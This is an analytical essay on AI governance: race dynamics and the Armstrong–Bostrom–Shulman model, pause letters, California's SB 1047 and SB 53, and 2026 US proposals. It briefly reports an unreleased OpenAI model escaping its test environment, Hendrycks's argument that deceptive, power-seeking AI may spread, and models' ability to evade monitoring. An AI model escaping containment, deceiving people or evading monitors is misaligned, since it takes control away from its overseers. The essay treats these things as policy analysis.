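In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) accuse both sides of determinism. They compared three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded to study AI's effects on marginalised people. They found that each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is research led by the communities that technology harms.

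Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's outlook fatalistic, which uses the word too loosely. A doctor who tells a patient he will die without an operation is not a fatalist, because she thinks he can choose to have it. MIRI likewise predicts disaster if companies continue and asks governments to stop them. The criticism does apply to how few outcomes MIRI considers. Presenting the choice as one between a worldwide halt and extinction makes partial measures such as better testing look useless before anyone has examined them.

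Jedlička has a better case against a different group of safety writers. They imagine people gradually losing control, without a machine rebellion, as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. Jedlička objects that these scenarios include the pressures that worsen the loss of control but leave out those that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

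The scenario writers could reply that they want to persuade people to resist by describing what will happen if nobody does. That is a reasonable way to write a warning, but estimating how likely such a future is also requires estimating how many people will resist it, and how well.

### How quickly society would change

According to Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, many people in AI safety now expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, produce superintelligence soon afterwards and transform the world very quickly. The prediction of rapid transformation relies on an especially strong form of the claim that technology shapes society.

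Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject that step. They consider AI transformative but expect the speed of the transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They define technological determinism as the view that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, and they attribute this view to many AI chief executives. Their example is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which fits the definition imperfectly because he also expects experiments and institutions to slow AI down.

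In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison with electricity is helpful because factory owners first used electric motors to drive machinery laid out for steam engines, and took decades to redesign their buildings and see large gains. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses will also have to change its staffing, insurance and liability rules.

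Institutions offer less protection inside an AI company. A developer that lets AI design its next model doesn't need a hospital board's approval and can reorganise its own work in weeks. Narayanan acknowledges that a fully automated loop could take away the human control he wants to preserve. He suggests that governments regulate it, which assumes that companies can still choose not to build it.

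### Calls to stop

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a halt if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It cited limits on human cloning and germline editing as examples of earlier restraint. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell were among the first of more than 30,000 people to sign.

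No leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI. But the letter made it respectable to argue publicly for stopping, which Grace's colleagues had avoided doing. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since.

In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

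Both calls assume that people can avoid building a dangerous system for some time. The 2023 letter assumed that AI development could be stopped for six months. The 2025 statement assumes that governments can prevent superintelligence until the statement's two conditions are met, which could take decades. Neither assumes that they can prevent it forever, so a signatory can accept Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability. However, someone who believes that AGI will arrive soon whatever anyone does cannot consistently sign either one.

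Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, helped to found the institute. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) argues for preventing, perhaps permanently, the development of AI that outperforms nearly everyone at most intellectual work, by limiting how much computing power developers may use. Aguirre wrote that most people would find it sensible not to build machines smarter than themselves, but that hardly anyone in the AI community took this position. He thought people could get nearly all the benefits they wanted from less powerful systems. Mechanize's founders would reply that a country that settled for less powerful systems would soon lose to one that did not.

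## Competition and racing: natural fact or human choice

Mechanize's founders think a cautious country would lose to a reckless one, and many AI developers say the same about companies. These developers say they would like more time for safety but that a rival would use it to overtake them. Some believe that competition drives out restraint everywhere, as a law of nature. Others mean only that current incentives favor haste, in which case new rules or rewards could favor caution instead. Critics suspect that developers hurry partly because people keep telling them they are in a race.

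People in AI safety use the term "race dynamics" for the pressure on competing developers to cut back on safety to avoid falling behind. The best-known mathematical description of this pressure came from Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

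A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters. If µ is 10, the most skilful team will usually win however careful it is, but if µ is 0.1, the least careful team will nearly always win.

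Suppose that two teams are bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1), that µ is 1, and that neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

1. Both teams start with full precautions. Each has an even chance of winning and the winner's AI will work, so each expects a payoff of 0.5.
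2. One team considers reducing its safety to 0.9. It would then win 59.5% of the time, and its AI would work in 90% of those cases. Its expected payoff would rise to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.536.
3. The other team can do the same sum, so it cuts its own precautions. Each cut gives the rival a reason for another.
4. The cuts stop paying once both teams reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 would still win 59.5% of the time but would expect only 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238.

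The teams end up with a 50% chance of disaster and half the payoff they would have had if both had stayed careful. Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The general formula for teams that know nobody's capability is:

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if µ is at least *e* × *n*

With five bitter rivals instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Two rivals half as hostile would keep full precautions.

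Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up. When every team's capability is known to all, the most capable team always wins, but it has to reduce its safety to stay ahead if the runner-up is close behind. Its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity toward the other teams, up to a maximum of 1.

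Extra teams usually add to the danger too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With µ at 10 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 0.75% with two teams to 0.04% with five.

### What the model leaves out

This model has a single race with one prize. Real companies release a new AI system every few months, so they can reward a rival's restraint or retaliate against its haste. The model also treats every precaution as a delay, although customers pay for reliable products and some safety research has made AI more useful. It is too optimistic in assuming that a losing team's reckless AI never does any harm once a careful team has won. It also leaves out the public, so in a disaster each team loses its payoff of 1, however many other people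 die.

The model also does not explain why the teams dislike one another, why there are five of them rather than two, or why any of them entered the race. Armstrong and colleagues took these things as given in the mathematics but treated them as things people can change when they recommended that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. The model describes a set of payoffs, and in their own example a moderate drop in enmity removes the danger completely.

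### Competition as a force of nature

Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, comes much closer to treating competition as a law. Alexander took the name Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out everyone's profits. If they all install a filter that costs $300 a month, they each earn $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off. He makes $999 while the others make $699, and they copy him until nobody uses a filter and all the profits are gone again.

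Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and much else. He thought that competitors who sacrifice some other value for an advantage do well, and that those who refuse eventually disappear. He acknowledged that governments and other kinds of coordination hold this process back, but he expected technology to weaken them. He hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to stop destructive competition. Developers are already in a dangerous race to build superintelligence, and most people outside the culture described in earlier sections would have thought of a treaty first.

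The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying people in the position of Alexander's fish farmers, many of whom, unlike the farmers, managed to cooperate. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen had fought over the best places to put their nets. From the 1970s they drew lots for the places every September and moved along by one each day. Everyone got a turn at the good spots, and anyone who cheated was likely to be caught by the fisherman whose turn it was. Alanya had only about a hundred fishermen, and they could see one another's boats. There are fewer companies at the forefront of AI, but their work is much harder to monitor.

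Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, based a similar argument on biology in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well traits spread. He argued that AI systems meet these conditions because developers produce many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that fail to sell. Companies and armies under pressure will choose systems that act without waiting for human approval. A system that deceives people or gathers power may spread faster than one that does not, even if nobody wanted it to.

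Kevin Kelly also compared markets to evolution, and concluded that governments should leave them alone. Hendrycks makes the same comparison but expects the process to end badly, so he wants people to intervene. He recommends designing AI systems' goals carefully and creating institutions that help developers cooperate.

Hendrycks's analogy leaves more room for choice than the title suggests. Wolves became dogs because people kept the friendlier animals, and buyers, courts and engineers can likewise decide which AI systems to keep. His best answer is that competition also affects the people making those decisions. A company that rejects a profitable but deceitful system may lose to one that accepts it, unless something prevents both from using it.

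### The critics of race talk

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talking about a race is dangerous even if no race exists. A government that thinks it is racing will hide its research, hurry its safety checks and avoid talks. Its rivals will notice and do the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran Cambridge's centre on existential risk, so the criticism came from inside AI safety. He later called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of an essay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites that essay, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

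The atomic bomb is an uncomfortable precedent. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, he left the project, but almost everyone else stayed and finished the bomb.

The AI Now Institute regards the race with China mainly as a tool for getting favourable policies. It has argued since 2023 that American companies invoke China to escape privacy rules and competition law, and to win public money. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which advised him to answer calls to split up Facebook by saying "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The argument is convenient for American companies but could still be true, since Chinese companies do compete with them. But the notes used it to defend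 Facebook, whose advertising business had little to do with national security.

These criticisms apply better to countries than to companies. The rivalry that led Google to rush out Bard over its own staff's objections was real.

Katja Grace accepts that developers feel pressure but thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for it. In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", published by TIME in May 2023, she argued that the side with more weapons is safer in an ordinary arms race, but if hasty AI development might kill everyone, the fastest developer gains nothing by being first. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They could all reach it by walking carefully, while running could break the ice under everyone. But one of them thinks that Bob may start running, and that it would be better to run first because Bob is clumsier.

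### When racing stops paying

Small changes to the two bitter rivals' payoffs are enough to keep them careful. Reducing safety from 1 to 0.9 raised a team's expected payoff by only 0.036, so a fine of 0.05 would remove the incentive if an inspector always noticed the cut. A reward for careful teams, such as attracting better engineers, would have the same effect.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and deny that racing would be rational for the United States even now. People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected superintelligence to be decisive would have reason to attack before America built it. The superintelligence might also be impossible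 to control, and anyone who did control it could dispense with democracy.

Some researchers conclude that countries competing over AI face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even when it knows the other will hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

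The two bitter rivals can end up in either. Suppose that they can no longer shave off a little safety at a time, and have to choose between full precautions and half. A team's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps full precautions | Rival keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| Team keeps full precautions | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Team keeps half | 0.44 | 0.25 |

A team that trusts its rival to stay careful now does best by staying careful too. Cutting its precautions in half would let it win 87.5% of the time, but half of those wins would end in disaster. A team that expects its rival to cut precautions will cut them too. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance that the rival stays careful, above which a team does better by staying careful itself.

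Much therefore depends on how dangerous people think haste is. A leader who believes hurrying lowers the chance of success only from 100% to 90% will want to hurry, while one who expects it to fall to 50% will not, provided the other side can show that it is holding back. Katzke and Futerman may be right about governments that fear losing control, but many officials do not believe the danger is that large. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Their co-author Anthony Aguirre had already campaigned for one.

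The formula for teams that know one another's capabilities also applies to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Such limits may lengthen America's lead, which would let its companies be more careful, but they may also increase enmity between the two countries. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

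Anthropic's leaders say that competition can reward safety as well as punish it. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei conceded that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, and described Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

Two months later, Amodei (2026) explained the mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

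In the model's terms, Anthropic is trying to add a reward for careful teams. This could work, but the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and recruits can only reward practices they know about. He also admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the company in front, but that company speeds up everyone else. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier.

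That estimate comes from METR, which had unusual access to the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it would not help other developers. The model partly supports this secrecy, because knowledge of rivals' abilities can make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and in this case it kept readers from checking METR's conclusions.

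In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks the race is not inevitable but results from market incentives that regulation could change. He complains that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants rivals to do. However, a proposal can be good even if it benefits the person making it. Anthropic's actions when caution goes against its interests are better evidence of its motives.

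There is a little evidence of this kind. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Anthropic decided in November to delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. The delay is small compared with the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had worked for both leading rivals. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his claim that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (PBS, 2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of concentrating on beating each other.

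Coxon had less reason to exaggerate Anthropic's importance than former employees who hold shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

His account is good evidence that rivalry preoccupied people inside both companies, but it cannot show that they had no alternative. Events that summer suggest they had some choice. In August, OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% more computing power, and Anthropic saw no need to pause (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

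OpenAI did not collapse; on 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. By then, Altman had told his staff that he might seek a voluntary pause together with rival companies. Coxon's post, which had more than 115 million views within days, may have encouraged him, though the model's escape had already given him a reason.

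One researcher's departure barely changes a company's payoffs, but a mass departure might change them substantially. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman his job back by threatening to leave together.

### Agreed limits on capability

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", partly because it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still praises competition because it "drives progress", but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

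*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for limits that would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wants every company to follow the same rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". This argument about payoffs makes sense only if the companies can change them. The post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

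OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that loss. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right word a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

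Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought using loss as a limit had three drawbacks.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

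Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ran into the same difficulty. It limited the great powers' battleships, and they began competing to build cruisers just below its 10,000-ton threshold. The treaty still prevented a battleship race for more than a decade, and a second agreement in 1930 dealt with the cruisers. An imperfect measure can be worth having if the parties keep correcting it. Kaplan wants companies to track three other things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade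 monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of the research and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

When two rivals had only two choices, each had to be at least two-thirds sure of the other before restraint made sense. Rivals have little reason for such confidence if it rests on a number that a company can manipulate. Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot examine.

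## Markets, regulation and the role of the state

A government could check the companies' numbers itself and punish any company that cheated. The people Barbrook and Cameron attacked in 1995 would have hated this, since hostility to government was a core part of the Californian ideology. Proposals for governing advanced AI mostly take one of four positions:

1. No special rules. Ordinary law is enough, because victims and prosecutors can take a developer to court after something goes wrong, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026.
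2. Voluntary commitments. Companies promise to take precautions but can change their minds.
3. Binding oversight. The law demands precautions, and a regulator or court can fine a company or block a model.
4. An international halt. Governments agree to stop everyone from building more powerful systems.

Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can. The best-known AI safety groups have campaigned for binding oversight, and some want AI development halted.

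### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's organisation, and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computer operations.

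Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from, for example, a biological weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and disasters on that scale caused by a model acting largely on its own.

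The bill would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them. It would also have protected whistleblowers, created a state Board of Frontier Models and begun planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Barbrook and Cameron, who admired Minitel, would probably have liked CalCompute best.

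These powers are a long way from leaving technology to the market, but companies would still have owned their models, competed for profit and written their own safety plans. In Fortune (2024), Wiener called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that it required only reasonable care from developers, the usual standard in American negligence law. He also campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, which shields American shipping from foreign competition. Like the safety researcher with a "huge prior" against stopping technology, he treats AI as an exception.

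Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk supported the bill, which would probably have covered Musk's own company. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before a model had done harm. Wiener accepted several, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

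OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, along with the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and a state law might drive companies out of California. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that it would apply to companies doing business in the state, wherever they had their offices. The investors warned that founders could go to prison. An early version required developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but Wiener removed that clause.

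Meta and several academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, feared the bill would harm models that developers publish for anyone to download and alter. This objection had more substance. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer still controlled, but the developer also had to judge in advance whether altered copies would be dangerous. Some companies might have stopped publishing their models to avoid the risk.

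Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry before the veto. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted that there was a problem to solve, but objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that it would impose strict rules on large models doing harmless work and none on small, dangerous ones, giving the public a false sense of security.

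Newsom had a point about small models. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only a new law could have lowered the $100 million threshold. Even so, danger from small models is a reason to regulate more of them, not to exempt the largest ones. His point about how models are used also fits some risks better than others. A model that gives bad medical advice is dangerous mainly in a clinic, but one that can escape its developer's control is dangerous before anyone uses it.

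### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
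| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety |
| New state board | Yes | No |
| Plan for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not specify how safe a model must be. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, explains that developers only have to describe whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The committee wanted outside audits from 2030, but the final law left them out. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell criticises late amendments that reduced the number of employees the law protects.

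SB 53 falls between voluntary commitments and full oversight. The leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, and the law now requires them to do so and to follow the plans. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even this version.

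### Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask for far more than Wiener did. They want a treaty requiring the most powerful AI chips to be kept in data centres that international inspectors could monitor. They suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024, about as many as fit in one server, without supervision. Publishing research on more efficient AI methods would also be illegal, because these would let people do more with hidden chips.

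If a country refused to join and built a large data centre anyway, the treaty's members would have to be ready to destroy it. Yudkowsky had written in TIME in 2023 that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Libertarians generally think that people may do what they like with their property until they harm someone, and should pay for any harm they cause. The treaty would restrict what people can own and publish even if they had harmed nobody. It would also create an authority that people could not escape by moving to another country. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that governments have to act beforehand because nobody could be compensated after human extinction.

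Some libertarian philosophy allows for this. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick accepted that a community may forbid very risky activities if it compensates the people disadvantaged by the ban. That could justify forbidding someone to build a superintelligence. The argument is harder to apply to everyone who owns nine chips, since most of them would never try to build one. The treaty is reasonable only if the danger is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in a million would be right to fear the inspectors more than superintelligence.

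Yudkowsky, once a regular on the largely libertarian Extropian mailing list, now wants stricter state control of computing than almost any other public figure.

### Washington in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

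The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, states that by 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will bring in technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

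Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model.

Two weeks before the accord, safety groups had asked for much more. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and many other organisations demanded mandatory standards set by the government, arguing that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. The last three have campaigned for decades for tighter control of business and politics, which puts them far from the Californian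 ideology.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

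The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The regulator could set legally binding limits on how fast a company's models improve, similar to the limits OpenAI wants companies to agree on among themselves. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

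None of these proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a recent change. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and none of the three proposals is law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

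On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Critics, including Hashim and colleagues' magazine Transformer, said it was weaker than the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

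Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. A lawyer he quotes expects them to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The court would have to consider the possible harm to a model's developer and users from blocking it, but the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry".

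There is a case for requiring a court's approval, since an administration might otherwise block a model to punish a company it disliked. But a judge who had to be sure of an imminent disaster might not act until it was too late. The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

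Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws in the company's draft bill "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a circulated draft becomes the starting point for bargaining, so a weak draft makes a weaker law more likely.

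Dario Amodei responded to the critics on 7 December in a post that 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates into Chinese. He admitted that the clause on state laws was too broad, and promised to support mandatory testing, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum. Anthropic's lobbying on the SAFE AI Act will show how far it keeps these promises.

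### Whether regulation protects the leading companies

Andreessen's "bootleggers" are executives who welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. American aviation was good evidence for his argument, since the Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new major airlines from 1938 to 1978. Anthropic invited comparison with aviation in June 2026 by proposing tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

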